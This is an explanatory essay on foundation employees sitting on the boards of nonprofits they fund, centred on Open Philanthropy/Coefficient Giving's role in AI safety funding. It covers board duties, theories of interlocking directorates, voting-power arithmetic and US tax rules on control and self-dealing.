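# Funder staff on the boards and advisory bodies of the nonprofits they fund, with AI safety as the main case

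## What a board seat or advisory role gives a funder

In March 2017 the funder Open Philanthropy announced that it had recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit developing artificial intelligence (AI). According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), the funder's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and help oversee its work on safety and governance.

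Some foundations have employees or close associates on the boards or advisory bodies of the nonprofits they fund. This happens in many fields, but it deserves particular attention in AI safety, the research and policy work that aims to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, because one funder has supplied much of the money there. The practice raises the questions of whether a seat can let a funder steer a nonprofit's strategy and, if so, what guards against misuse of that power. Whether a seat helps the nonprofit get money is a separate question. An organization could receive larger grants because a funder's employee sits on its board, even if that employee has no effect on how it spends them.

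### What a nonprofit board does

A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its board of directors, sometimes called trustees, has final authority and is legally responsible for the organization. BoardSource, an American organization that advises nonprofit boards, lists their duties in *What Are the Basic Responsibilities of Nonprofit Boards?* (2010). The board first decides what the nonprofit is for and whom it mainly serves. It then selects the chief executive, and afterwards supports and evaluates that person.

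The board's greatest power is probably choosing the chief executive. As The NonProfit Times' *Does Your Board Know Its Business?* explains, the board also sets the executive's pay, assesses performance and, if necessary, dismisses the executive and finds another. The executive and staff usually draft the strategy and run the programs, and a board may do little more than question and approve what they propose, but the staff report to someone the board can remove. The board also approves the annual budget, which determines how much of a strategy the organization can carry out.

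The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *What Nonprofit Boards Need to Do to Protect the Public Interest* traces most of these tasks to three legal duties. The duty of care means meeting often enough and watching closely enough to ensure that staff and money serve the mission. The duty of loyalty means acting in the organization's best interest. The duty of obedience means following the law and the organization's own policies and mission. A director owes the duty of loyalty to the organization she governs, regardless of who employs her or nominated her.

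Some less prominent board duties become important when a director works for a funder. BoardSource's *Board Responsibilities and Structures* (2021) lists securing adequate resources among the board's responsibilities, so other directors may reasonably hope that a funder's employee will help with that. The board must also set requirements for new members and evaluate its own performance. In many nonprofits, sitting directors elect new ones, so a funder's employee on the board has a say in who governs later.

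### What a director can do that a grant officer cannot

A grant officer, who investigates possible grantees for a funder and recommends which of them should get money, has a good deal of influence even without a board seat. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes the work of grant officers at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. A typical grant there needs active approval from only one person besides the officer who leads the investigation. Officers also encourage grantees to propose bigger plans, with more money for computing power and higher salaries. Two of them recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety laboratory. Two others recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI and is roughly tripling its capacity. The funder also considers it part of its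 job to help create organizations that it thinks should exist but don't.

A grant officer has the most influence when a grant comes up for approval or renewal, and less in the years between. Many funders ask for the most recent board-approved budget, according to The NonProfit Times, so the officer may be reading a budget the directors have already voted on. A funder employee who sits on the board votes on that budget before it takes effect, and her vote covers money from every donor, even those who disagree with her employer. She can also vote to replace the chief executive. She can ask for information that a grant agreement would not require the organization to share, and she hears about problems while the board is still deciding how to respond.

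A single seat does not give a funder control. A board acts by voting, so a director normally has no authority to give the staff orders on her own, and on a board of seven she needs three others to agree with her. She also has to act for the grantee, while a grant officer may openly pursue the funder's goals. Other directors may well listen more carefully to someone whose employer pays a large part of the bills, but that influence comes mainly from the money, and a grant officer who calls the chief executive has it too.

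Funders and their advisers describe the benefits of a seat differently. Council on Foundations' *Pros and Cons of Sharing Board Members With Grantees*, advice from an American association of grantmakers, lists a better understanding of particular nonprofits, more insight into how nonprofits work in the community, and a wider pool of volunteers, but not influence over the grantee's strategy. By contrast, Open Philanthropy said in 2017 that it expected most of the benefit of its OpenAI grant to come from the partnership, particularly the chance to play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

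### Director, observer, adviser and grant officer

A funder's staff member can have a full board seat, no role, or something in between. The usual terms are as follows.

| Position | Vote | Access to meetings and papers | Legal duty to the grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director (board seat) | Yes | Attends board meetings and sees the papers | Yes, including the duty of loyalty |
| Board observer | No | Attends board meetings and sees the papers | Normally no duty to govern; may have agreed to keep information confidential |
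| Adviser (advisory role) | No | Sees what the organization chooses to share | Normally no duty to govern |
| Grant officer with no role | No | Sees applications, budgets and reports that the funder asks for | No duty to govern; works for the funder |

Organizations vary these terms. A board may let observers speak freely, or may ask them to leave during confidential discussions. If a board rarely takes contested votes, an observer who argues well could have nearly as much influence as a director. An adviser's influence depends more on the organization's goodwill, since the organization decides what to ask and may ignore the answer.

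People can also misjudge how much power an advisory body has. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) describes a case where outside organizations advised a funder, the reverse of the usual direction. In 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed by the investor Jaan Tallinn and a second donor, set up a panel of nine to give opinions on disputed grants. The company that organizes the fund's grant rounds later explained that the panel had no decision-making power, and that the company's earlier messages had wrongly presented the panel as able to approve or veto grants.

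### Whose seat it is

A funder's employee may hold a board seat as the funder's representative or in a personal capacity. In the first case, the grant's terms may give the funder a right to the seat, and the funder may expect to name a successor if the employee changes jobs. Someone who serves in a personal capacity typically joined because the nonprofit wanted her expertise, and she can stay on if she leaves the funder. Either the funder or the nonprofit may propose the arrangement. The Council on Foundations opens its advice with a nonprofit that asks a member of a foundation's board or staff to join its board.

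This distinction helps in judging a funder's intentions but matters less in law, because both kinds of director owe the same duty of loyalty to the grantee. It can also be hard for outsiders to see, since a nonprofit may publish its directors' names and employers without saying whom, if anyone, they represent.

Current staff differ from funder associates, who have close ties to the funder but aren't on its staff, such as paid advisers, recent employees and members of the funder's board. An employee depends on the funder for a salary and has a manager there. A former employee may have no remaining reason to please the funder, while a member of the funder's board may have more power over grants than any employee. In 2017, two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were also technical advisors to Open Philanthropy. Counting only staff would miss ties like theirs, but it would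 also be wrong to treat every associate as the funder's agent.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, has been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety over the past decade. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures, in what Coefficient Giving (2025) calls its "founding partnership". According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*, most of the staff work for two entities that make no grants. Those who investigate and recommend grants typically work for Coefficient Giving LLC, and those who mainly do research for Coefficient Giving Research. The money comes from the Good Ventures Foundation, Coefficient Giving Advisors (a public charity), the Coefficient Giving Action Fund (a social welfare organization), and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts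 whose donors recommend grants). Tuna chairs the LLC's board, whose other members are Moskovitz, the chief executive Alexander Berger, and Elie Hassenfeld, who runs the charity evaluator GiveWell.

This structure affects who counts as "funder staff." Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* describes the organization's employees as "outsourced foundation staff" for Good Ventures, and in May 2025 Open Philanthropy stated that Good Ventures had no employees of its own. Anyone who searched grantees' boards only for Good Ventures employees would therefore have found none. The seats that matter are those of Coefficient's employees, because Good Ventures releases the money on their advice.

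Donors other than Good Ventures have become more important to Coefficient. Berger (2026) reported in *2025 Letter from the CEO* that Coefficient directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, including over $200 million from other donors. Coefficient also has definite views on which AI work to support. Tuna told The Chronicle of Philanthropy in November 2025 that bias and job disruption deserve attention, but that Coefficient's advantage is in helping make increasingly capable systems safe. A nonprofit with different priorities would have reason to care how those views reach its board.

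Coefficient's share of AI safety funding is large but hard to state exactly. In October 2025, shortly before it changed its name, Coefficient Giving said that it and Good Ventures accounted for "a concentrated share" of philanthropic money in the field. It added that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their funding to come from a single source. Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, puts Coefficient's giving at $409 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026. Those amounts are about 72 percent of the 2025 total for the funders in its main table and about 54 percent of the 2026 total.

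These percentages are rough because many of Manifund's entries are best guesses and some money appears twice when one funder gives through another. The 2025 figure for Coefficient also includes $85 million from a fund that supports work on other catastrophic risks as well as AI; without it, the share falls to about two thirds. The calculation excludes government programs and the safety teams inside AI companies. The direction of change is clearer. Coefficient Giving counts $168 million in commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. Its share still appears to be falling because other large donors are arriving, including the OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026. Outside Coefficient, Moskovitz is also funding $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and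 Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, so his and Tuna's combined share is somewhat higher than Coefficient's figures suggest.

### Two kinds of conflict

A person with ties to both a funder and a grantee can face a conflict of interest at either organization. A grantmaking conflict is the risk that the tie biases the funder's decision to give the grantee money. For example, a foundation board member who also sits on the board of a nonprofit applying for a grant may favor the application because she knows and likes the nonprofit. The Council on Foundations expects that a foundation's policy would require her to disclose the tie and abstain from the vote.

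A governance conflict is the risk that a director's tie to the funder biases the decisions they make for the grantee. One could arise at GiveWell. Tuna sits on its board and Hassenfeld sits on Coefficient's, so there is a board interlock (a link between two organizations through a person who serves both) in each direction. GiveWell discloses that Coefficient and Good Ventures have also supported its operations, up to a cap of 20 percent of its operating expenses. If GiveWell's directors had to decide whether to rely less on that money, Tuna would be voting on a matter in which the funder she chairs had an interest.

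Recusal, which means staying out of the discussion, the vote or both, covers only decisions at the organization where it happens. An employee who takes no part in the funder's decision on a grant can still vote on the grantee's budget a week later. Confidentiality is another difficulty. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* lists it, along with the duty of loyalty, as a point on which board service can clash with an employee's responsibilities. For example, a director might learn at a board meeting that the grantee will run out of cash within months. Her colleagues at the funder would want to know this before approving another grant, but the board might have good reasons to keep it private until it had a plan.

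## Theories of how shared board members carry influence

Scholars first became interested in shared directors because of banks. In 1912 and 1913, the Pujo Committee of the U.S. Congress investigated a small group of New York bankers who sat on the boards of companies they financed. Most later research also concerns business, where a shared director may link a company to a lender, supplier or competitor. A foundation employee on a grantee's board most resembles the banker, since her employer supplies the money. But a foundation doesn't expect repayment, so what it hopes to gain from the seat is less obvious.

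The main theories differ on who benefits from a shared director, and so on what to expect when a funder's employee joins a board.

### Bringing an outsider inside

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Co-optation means bringing outsiders who could threaten an organization into its leadership so that they support it. Selznick studied the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity in the American South. The agency needed allies among the region's farmers, so it let the state agricultural colleges run its farm program. One of the agency's three directors, a former university president, championed the colleges on the board. This arrangement won the agency local political support but gave the colleges and the farm lobby a real say in its policy. Selznick thought their influence helped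 explain, for example, why the agency stopped buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use.

In Selznick's terms, co-optation is informal when an organization shares power with outsiders without announcing it, and formal when it gives them visible positions but little power.

A nonprofit could co-opt a funder's employee formally or informally. If the co-optation is formal, other donors see a respected name on the website and the nonprofit's strategy doesn't change. If it is informal, the nonprofit drops or reshapes programs that the funder dislikes, perhaps before anyone asks it to. In both cases, we would expect the nonprofit to invite whichever outsider could do it the most damage by withdrawing. *Missing in Action* (2015), an essay on Selznick's legacy, emphasizes his concern with informal co-optation, in which interest groups deflect an organization from its goals.

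According to *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields* (2021), a chapter on Selznick's ideas, his book inspired scholars to study organizations as sites of political struggle between interest groups. But his evidence comes from one government agency, and *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the agency's early years, puts much more weight on open conflict and domination. Selznick's study shows how an organization can give up some of its independence in exchange for support, but not how often that happens.

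Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), made co-optation part of a broader theory called resource dependence. Every organization needs things that others control, such as money, and they argued that this dependence makes outside control "both possible and almost inevitable." One way an organization can try to manage its dependence is co-optation, which here means giving a board seat to someone from the organization it depends on. A nonprofit that gives a seat to its funder hopes for advice, early warning of changes in the funder's plans, and a commitment to keep giving. The funder gets a closer view of the nonprofit and a chance to object.

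If this theory is right, board seats should go to the funders that supply the most money, become more common as a nonprofit relies more heavily on one source, and matter less once it finds other sources. Pfeffer had earlier found something similar in a random sample of 80 nonfinancial corporations, where the size and makeup of boards varied with how much each company needed to win over outsiders. Companies whose boards differed more from the pattern he estimated also tended to do worse than others in their industry. This is a correlation, and badly run companies may also choose their directors badly.

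Pfeffer and Salancik also held that influence runs in more than one direction. A funder's employee who spends years on a nonprofit's board may come to like the staff, take pride in their work and argue for them at the funder. The nonprofit has then gained influence over the funder, and its grants would probably grow while its strategy stayed the same. Larger grants after an employee joins the board are therefore weak evidence that the funder is steering the nonprofit.

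### The board as the donors' monitor

Selznick, Pfeffer and Salancik treat the outside director mainly as someone the organization needs to win over. Economists have tended to see her as someone who monitors the managers. In *Separation of Ownership and Control* (1983), Eugene Fama and Michael Jensen asked how an organization can survive when the people who run it don't bear most of the financial consequences of their decisions.

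Fama and Jensen divided a decision into four steps. Someone proposes it (initiation), someone approves it (ratification), someone carries it out (implementation), and someone checks the results and rewards or penalizes those responsible (monitoring). They argued that organizations protect the people who supply the money by separating initiation and implementation, which managers handle, from ratification and monitoring, which a board handles. The board also hires, pays and fires the top managers.

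An outsider can buy a badly run company's shares and replace its management, but nobody can take over a nonprofit that way. If a nonprofit's board consisted of staff and experts the staff had picked, donors would have little protection against waste or theft. Fama and Jensen therefore expected nonprofit boards to have few employees as voting members and to consist largely of substantial donors who serve without pay. Someone who keeps giving her own money or time has a reason to watch how the organization uses it, and her presence reassures other donors. On this account, all donors benefit, including those without a board seat.

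If the theory holds, a board with a funder's representative should scrutinize budgets and executives more closely, and other donors should be more willing to give. The seat should be most useful where donors have few other ways to check the work. AI safety research may be one such field, since a donor without technical training can't easily tell a good research agenda from a poor one.

Fama and Jensen supported their claims about nonprofits with descriptions of universities, performing groups and churches rather than a count of who sits on boards. They observed that lay councils in Protestant and Jewish congregations have the power to approve and monitor spending. Catholic parishes, their one exception, also have councils, but these only give advice, and the clergy control the money. In Fama and Jensen's view, a donor with an advisory role isn't doing the board's job.

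The theory applies less well to foundation employees than to donors. A program officer is paid to give away someone else's money, so other donors can infer less from her presence on a board than from a large personal gift. She may also both propose and approve decisions, roles that Fama and Jensen separate. As noted earlier, grant officers at Coefficient Giving encourage grantees to propose bigger plans. An officer who helped design such a plan and then voted for it as a director would be doing both. And a monitor who works for one donor may watch more carefully for departures from that donor's priorities than for problems that would worry the others.

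### Whether the link changes anything

By the 1990s there was a large literature on board interlocks and a good deal of doubt about its value. In *What Do Interlocks Do?* (1996), the sociologist Mark Mizruchi reviewed research on why interlocks form and what they lead to, and answered the field's main critics. One objection, which he described as the "so what?" question, was that finding a shared director is of little interest unless the link affects what one of the organizations does.

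Interlocks have many possible causes. Competitors might use them to collude, and lenders to monitor borrowers. A company may want a famous name. A director may want the prestige or the fee, or may be a friend of people already on the board. Who gains depends on the cause, and you can't tell the cause from a list of directors. Friendship is a serious possibility in a field as small as AI safety, where funders and grantees often worked together before taking their current jobs.

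Researchers can narrow the possibilities by checking whether an organization's behavior changed after the link formed, and by looking at what happens when a shared director dies or retires unexpectedly. If the link mattered to the two organizations, they should replace the director with someone from the same organization. If they don't, the link probably came from the director's personal ties.

Another approach is to ask how many links would arise by chance. Edward Zajac (1988), in *Interlocking Directorates as an Interorganizational Strategy*, reexamined data that others had used to identify interlocks between competitors and built a baseline for judging whether the number was unusual. With nonprofits, too, if only a few dozen people understand a subject well enough to govern an organization that works on it, and one funder employs several of them, some of the funder's staff will end up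 on boards even if nobody is trying to place them there.

A director's position within the board may also affect their influence. In a 2017 dissertation on corporate boards, *Exploring the Organizational Effects of Directors' Embeddedness in Board Networks*, Hansin Bilgili examined when companies imitate the acquisitions of companies with which they share directors. The shared director's centrality on each board helped predict imitation, but the strength of ties among directors had no statistically significant effect. Researchers rarely get direct data on what happens inside boards, so Bilgili had to infer relationships from indicators such as social similarity and shared history. The centrality result suggests that two funder employees with the same kind of board seat could differ considerably in influence.

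### Five channels of influence

These theories are easier to test if we separate the routes by which a funder's employee could affect a grantee.

A shared board member can influence a nonprofit by voting and by shaping the agenda, meaning which questions reach the board and in what form. She can ask for a discussion of a neglected risk, or tell the staff in advance that she won't support a new office. The office may then never come up for a vote, and the minutes will show no disagreement.

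The third channel is inside information about budgets, disputes and legal problems, which a director gets early enough to act on. The fourth is power over the chief executive. The board exercises this power by voting, but it is a separate channel because it also works between votes. A chief executive who thinks two directors are losing confidence in her may change course long before anyone proposes replacing her.

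The last channel is the prospect of the next grant. The chief executive knows that the funder's employee on the board has colleagues who will decide on next year's money. The chief executive and the other directors may therefore defer to the employee even if nobody makes a threat or mentions the grant, and the employee may not realize this is happening.

Only some of these channels survive if the seat becomes a lesser role.

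| Channel | Director | Board observer | Adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | No | No |
| Agenda | Yes | Partly, if the board lets observers speak | Only on matters the organization raises |
| Inside information | Yes | Mostly, except for closed discussions | Only what the organization shares |
| Power over the chief executive | Yes | No formal power | No formal power |
| Link to the next grant | Yes | Yes | Yes |

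When a funder's employee moves from director to observer, she loses her formal powers but keeps her informal ones. The change helps if the worry is that the funder will replace the chief executive, but does much less to stop everyone in the room from deferring to the largest donor. An observer also normally lacks a director's legal duties, so she may feel freer to speak for her employer.

A board seat can also strengthen the link between a nonprofit's plans and its next grant. A funder's employee who sits on the board hears about those plans several times a year, earlier and in more detail than a grant officer who relies on applications and occasional calls. The nonprofit's staff therefore have many more occasions to wonder what the funder thinks.

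### How often one vote decides

Voting is the only channel of influence whose strength we can calculate, at least under simplifying assumptions. Suppose the majority decides and each of the other directors independently votes yes or no with equal probability. A director's voting power is then the probability that the others split evenly, so that her vote decides the outcome. Political scientists use this measure, the Banzhaf index, to compare voting power in legislatures.

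On a board of five, the funder's employee has four colleagues. If each is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the others, there are 16 equally likely combinations of votes. The colleagues split two to two in six of these, so her vote decides the outcome in 37.5 percent of cases.

Two directors who always vote together have much more power than one director voting alone. On a five-member board, the other three directors' votes can fall in eight ways. The pair decides the outcome in all but the two where those three agree, so if all eight are equally likely, it is decisive 75 percent of the time.

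Directors on real boards mostly agree, however, because staff tend to propose things they expect the board to accept, and because the directors have read the same papers and heard the same arguments. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation if each of the other directors has a 90 percent chance of approving a proposal, still independently of the rest.

| Board size | One director, others 50% likely to approve | Two who vote together, others 50% likely | One director, others 90% likely | Two who vote together, others 90% likely |
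|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 100% | 18% | 100% |
| 5 | 37.5% | 75% | 4.9% | 27% |
| 9 | 27.3% | 54.7% | 0.5% | 2.6% |

On a board of five that usually approves what it sees, a single director's vote changes the result about once in 20 decisions, compared with about once in 200 on a board of nine. These figures may be too high for routine business, because real directors influence one another, and someone who is losing an argument often goes along with the majority.

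A funder's influence on a board depends far more on the board's size and the funder's number of allies than on holding a single seat. On a board of three, two members who vote together decide every vote. Redwood Research has had a board that small. A funder could control such a board through one employee and either a close associate or a director who always follows the employee's lead.

The calculation leaves out persuasion and treats every decision as equally important. A director whose vote decides the outcome only once in ten years has still had a great deal of influence if that vote removed the chief executive.

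### Why boards use little of their power

Holden Karnofsky, whose board seat at OpenAI came with the 2017 grant, was serving on four boards besides Open Philanthropy's own when he published *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* (2022). More than half of his views about boards came from dealing with them as a grantmaker.

In his account, a majority of a nonprofit's directors can do anything, including dissolve the organization, yet boards rarely vote except to rubber-stamp proposals. They meet every few months, and the employees largely set the agenda. Directors have other jobs and often know almost nothing about the organization. When they ask energetic questions, they usually seem to be wasting everyone's time. They may not hear about serious problems, such as a chief executive performing badly.

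Karnofsky attributes this to directors having the power to make decisions without much time to understand them, clear responsibility for the result or much penalty for failure. He thinks work goes well when the same person has all four. It is often unclear which director is responsible for what, so each may assume someone else is checking. A company's directors at least know they should make money for shareholders, who can vote them out. A nonprofit's directors may not even agree on what its mission means, and nobody outside the board can dismiss them.

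He wants directors to concentrate on evaluating the chief executive, choosing and reviewing directors, protecting the board's own powers, and watching for risks of damage that a new chief executive couldn't undo, such as bankruptcy. On everything else they should offer opinions that the staff are free to ignore. His main test of a good director is whether she would get the chief executive replaced if, and only if, that would help the mission. He thinks it is bad for governance to choose directors for their ability to raise money, the motive that resource dependence theory predicts. But, in a view close to Fama and Jensen's, he names major funders among the people who might do the job well, because they may care enough about the mission to have difficult conversations.

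The essay is one person's opinion and deliberately gives no real examples. Its author also led a funder whose staff sat on grantees' boards, so he had a motive to think that funders make good directors. Still, his description of passive boards is unflattering to people in his position. It fits the assumption behind the last two columns of the table better than the one behind the first two.

When a board is passive, a funder's seat on it gives less day-to-day control than the seat's legal powers suggest, because the chief executive leads and the board mostly approves. But passivity can also increase the funder's influence. A funder's employee studies organizations in the field for her job, so she may be the best-informed person at board meetings apart from the staff. If the other directors are barely paying attention, they may let her review the chief executive or suggest new members, so one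 engaged director among four passive ones could have far more than a fifth of the board's influence.

### Influence without a seat

These theories leave open whether a board seat gives a funder more influence than its money already does. Suppose a funder supplies $7 million of a nonprofit's $10 million budget. If it doesn't renew, the nonprofit will have to dismiss much of its staff, so the chief executive will want to know what the funder thinks of her plans whether or not one of its employees sits on the board. A reader made this point in a comment on *Nonprofit Boards are Weird* on the online forum LessWrong. Objecting to the idea that boards are the only check on chief executives, the reader wrote that large funders of small organizations already have "enormous amounts of power" and often investigate thoroughly.

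Pfeffer and Salancik argue that dependence makes outside control almost inevitable. If so, a board seat may be a sign of the funder's influence rather than its source. A study could then find that grantees with funder staff on their boards defer more to the funder than other grantees do, simply because they rely more heavily on it.

The funder may also have chosen a grantee that already agreed with it. Funders look for, and sometimes help create, organizations that share their goals. A nonprofit whose founder has always wanted to work on the funder's favorite problem will follow the funder's priorities for years without anyone steering it, which looks just like obedience from outside. Selection could also hide real influence. If funders ask for seats mainly where they expect trouble, grantees with funder staff on their boards may look less compliant than the rest, even if the seats are working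 as the funders intended.

Agreement between a nonprofit and its funder isn't enough to show that a board seat matters, and neither is growth in the nonprofit's grants, the kind of outcome that statistical studies can most easily measure. Better evidence would come from comparing two nonprofits that depend equally on the same funder, only one of which has the funder's employee on its board, or from following one nonprofit over time. If the employee leaves the board while the grants continue at the same level, and the nonprofit then returns to a plan it had dropped, the seat probably made a difference. Even then, there could be another cause, because directors often leave when something else is changing, such as the chief executive or the funder's strategy.

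## What the law requires of a director who works for the funder

When a funder's employee joins the board of an American grantee, state law determines her duties to the nonprofit as a director. Federal tax law deals mostly with the funder, in particular whether it controls the nonprofit and whether its insiders profit from the grant.

### Duties to the grantee

The duty of care requires a director to inform herself and reach her own view, so a funder's employee does not meet it by simply voting the way her manager suggests.

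The duty of loyalty matters most when the funder and the grantee want different things. Suppose a funder wants two of its grantees to merge, and its employee sits on the board of one of them. She thinks the merger would suit the funder but end the nonprofit's best research program. As a director she has to vote against it, whatever her manager prefers, and if she can't do that she should stay out of the decision or resign. If she honestly believes the merger would be good for the nonprofit, she may argue and vote for it, even though her employer wants it too.

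The judgment is harder when the two organizations have almost the same goal. A nonprofit may exist to reduce the risks of advanced AI, and its funder may think another group would reduce them more with the same money. A director who agrees with the funder could vote to close the nonprofit and believe she was serving its purpose. A colleague could reply that she was putting the funder's portfolio ahead of the nonprofit. The duty of loyalty, stated in general terms, doesn't settle which of them is right.

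American lawyers usually treat confidentiality as part of the duty of loyalty. A funder's employee shouldn't tell her colleagues at the funder what she learns as a director unless the board agrees. The board can agree in advance, for example by letting her share budgets but not personnel matters or legal advice. The scope of the duty depends on state law, the bylaws and any agreement she has signed. If she learns that the grantee is running out of cash, she can stay out of the funder's grant decision and urge the grantee to tell the funder itself, but her colleagues may guess the reason for her silence.

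### The control test

Federal law has a specific test of control for private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one person, family or company. The Council on Foundations' *Sharing Board Members With Grantees* explains that a private foundation must pay out roughly 5 percent of its assets each year. Under section 4942 of the Internal Revenue Code, a grant normally doesn't count toward this payout if the foundation or its insiders control the grantee.

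The federal regulation *Reg. 53.4942(a)-3 Qualifying distributions defined* defines control as the ability, by combining votes or positions of authority, either to make the grantee spend money or to stop it from spending.

On a board of five where three votes approve any spending, two foundation insiders don't have control, because they can't pass a budget alone and the other three directors can pass one without them. Three insiders could pass a budget alone and block any they opposed. Control therefore depends on the voting rule and the size of the board as well as the number of insiders.

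| Board and votes needed to approve spending | Two insiders | Three insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Five directors, three votes | Can neither force nor block spending: no control | Can do both: control |
| Five directors, four votes | Can block spending: control | Can block spending: control |
| Four directors, three votes | Can block spending: control | Can do both: control |

On a five-person board, a bylaw that requires four votes to pass the budget gives two insiders a veto and therefore control, even though it may look like protection against a dominant funder. It is less clear how to treat temporary power, such as the two insiders' ability to tie a vote when one of the other three directors misses a meeting.

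This legal test of control is much narrower than the earlier calculation of voting power, in which two allies on a board of five could decide the outcome 75 percent of the time. Those two don't legally control the board, because the other three directors can always defeat them by voting together.

Conditions on a grant don't normally amount to control either. According to *Private foundations*, guidance from the IRS (the American tax agency), a foundation can require reports on how the grantee uses the money, whether it keeps to the grant's terms, and what progress it makes. Control means control of the organization itself, not just supervision of one grant. A funder could therefore supply 70 percent of a nonprofit's budget and review its spending every quarter without controlling it in this sense.

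### Grants to a nonprofit the funder controls

A foundation may still make a grant to a charity it controls, and the grant can count toward the payout if the charity distributes the full amount by the end of the tax year after the one in which it received the grant. Spending on its own charitable work can qualify, so the charity doesn't have to pass the money to another organization. The foundation also needs records of where the money went.

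The spending must also come out of the charity's capital, or "corpus," rather than income it already had to distribute. The Council on Foundations notes that this can be hard to document, because organizations other than private foundations spend little time on the distinction.

Because of the deadline, a foundation may not get full credit for a multi-year grant to a charity it controls. Suppose it pays the charity $3 million in 2026 for three years of work at $1 million a year. If the charity has no other income and keeps to the plan, it will have spent $2 million by the end of 2027, so at most $2 million counts. In one passage, the IRS's *Qualifying distributions to controlled exempt organizations* denies credit for the whole grant if any part misses the requirements. But the regulations, which carry more legal weight than a web page, give credit for the part that meets them.

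The Council on Foundations says these rules are meant to stop foundations from moving money between organizations they control instead of paying it out for charity. They don't exist to keep grantees independent, and a foundation that misses the deadline loses credit toward its payout but keeps its board seats. Losing that credit may matter very little. In one of the regulations' examples, a foundation tells its grantee not to bother redistributing a gift because the foundation has already paid out enough that year. Cari Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university center that studies philanthropy, that she and Dustin Moskovitz were approaching a "spend-down rate" of giving. If Good Ventures pays out well over 5 percent of its assets, the control test gives it little reason to avoid board seats.

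### Who counts as an insider

The tax code calls a foundation insider a "disqualified person," a term that doesn't imply wrongdoing. Under the Federal Regulations' *Reg. 53.4946-1 Definitions and Special Rules*, the category includes a foundation's directors, trustees and officers, its substantial contributors, and the families of all these people. Family includes spouses, parents and children, but not siblings. A company is also an insider if disqualified persons own more than 35 percent of its voting power. According to the IRS's *IRC Section 4946*, a substantial contributor is normally someone who has given a foundation more than $5,000 in total, if that is more than 2 percent of everything the foundation has received.

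A foundation's ordinary staff usually aren't disqualified persons. The IRS treats someone as an officer if the foundation's governing documents name her as one, or if she regularly exercises general authority over its administration or policy. A program officer who can only recommend grants for a superior's approval doesn't qualify as an officer, and neither do outside lawyers, accountants or investment advisers acting in those roles. An employee with the final say on a decision can face penalties for it as a "foundation manager," but that authority alone doesn't make her a disqualified person.

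If three program officers sat on the five-person board, it might have no disqualified persons. The foundation could still have a problem, because section 4942 also covers control by the foundation itself, including indirect control. A foundation that told its three employees how to vote would seem to have such control. If it let them vote as they thought best, it would be less clear whether it did.

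The IRS considered a similar question in *Rev. Rul. 80-207* (1980), under a related rule for charities that exist to support other charities. An organization that gave money to a university had four directors: a substantial contributor, two employees of a company in which he held more than 35 percent of the votes, and one person chosen by the university. Only the contributor was a disqualified person, and no director had a veto. The IRS still found indirect control, because the contributor was in a position to influence his company's employees. The related rule has its own threshold for control, half the votes or a veto, so the ruling doesn't settle how section 4942 applies. But it suggests that a foundation would be unwise to assume its employees don't count toward control.

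### When one organization recommends grants and another pays them

These rules are easiest to apply when a foundation's own employees handle its grants, but at Coefficient Giving, the staff of an LLC recommend grants, which separate entities then pay.

The payout rule in Section 4942 applies to a grant from the Good Ventures Foundation, a private foundation, but not to one from Coefficient Giving Advisors, a public charity. Whether the rule applies could therefore change with the source of the money, even if the same employee stayed on the same board.

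If Good Ventures pays, it matters whether the employee is an insider of the foundation (a "disqualified person"). Tuna and Moskovitz, as the foundation's main donors, would ordinarily be insiders. An adviser's employee who only recommends grants ordinarily wouldn't be. But the IRS's page on insiders cites a 1974 ruling about a bank that served as a foundation's trustee. Under that ruling, bank employees who ran the trust from day to day were disqualified persons, even though they answered to the bank's officers. The more a foundation leaves final decisions to an adviser's senior staff, the more those staff resemble the bank employees. It is unclear how far the IRS would extend the comparison.

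The LLC's ownership could also matter. If insiders owned more than 35 percent of the LLC, it would itself be an insider, and the IRS could apply its 1980 reasoning to the LLC's employees. Tuna and Moskovitz's seats on the LLC's board don't count toward the 35 percent, because the regulations exclude votes that someone has only as a director. Coefficient Giving's page about its structure lists the LLC's managers but not the LLC's owners.

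Money can also pass from a private foundation to a public charity and then to a nonprofit. Under federal regulations, this isn't a grant from the foundation to the nonprofit if the foundation hasn't earmarked the money and the charity chooses the recipient completely independently. The charity's independence would be harder to show if the same advisers recommended both payments, although a charity can take advice and still make its own decision.

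None of this implies that Coefficient or Good Ventures has broken a rule. A funder's staff may lawfully sit on a grantee's board, and the payout rule applies only if the funder's side can control the grantee.

### Personal gain

The rule against self-dealing, section 4941 of the tax code, bars most financial dealings between a private foundation and its insiders, even on terms that favor the foundation. For instance, a foundation can't rent an office from one of its directors at half the market price, though it may pay insiders reasonable amounts for certain personal services.

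A foundation's grant to a public charity isn't self-dealing merely because the two share a director. The regulations treat any goodwill or public recognition the director gets from the grant as incidental. Federal law doesn't require her to abstain when the foundation votes on the grant, according to the Council on Foundations' *Conflicts of Interest*, but many foundations' policies do. Some states also regulate votes in which a director has a financial interest.

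The Council on Foundations says self-dealing is less of a concern when people serve on other boards without pay, so a program officer who takes an unpaid seat on a public charity's board will seldom raise a self-dealing problem. Salaries are riskier. If a foundation director also works for the grantee, the Council advises against earmarking any of the grant for her pay.

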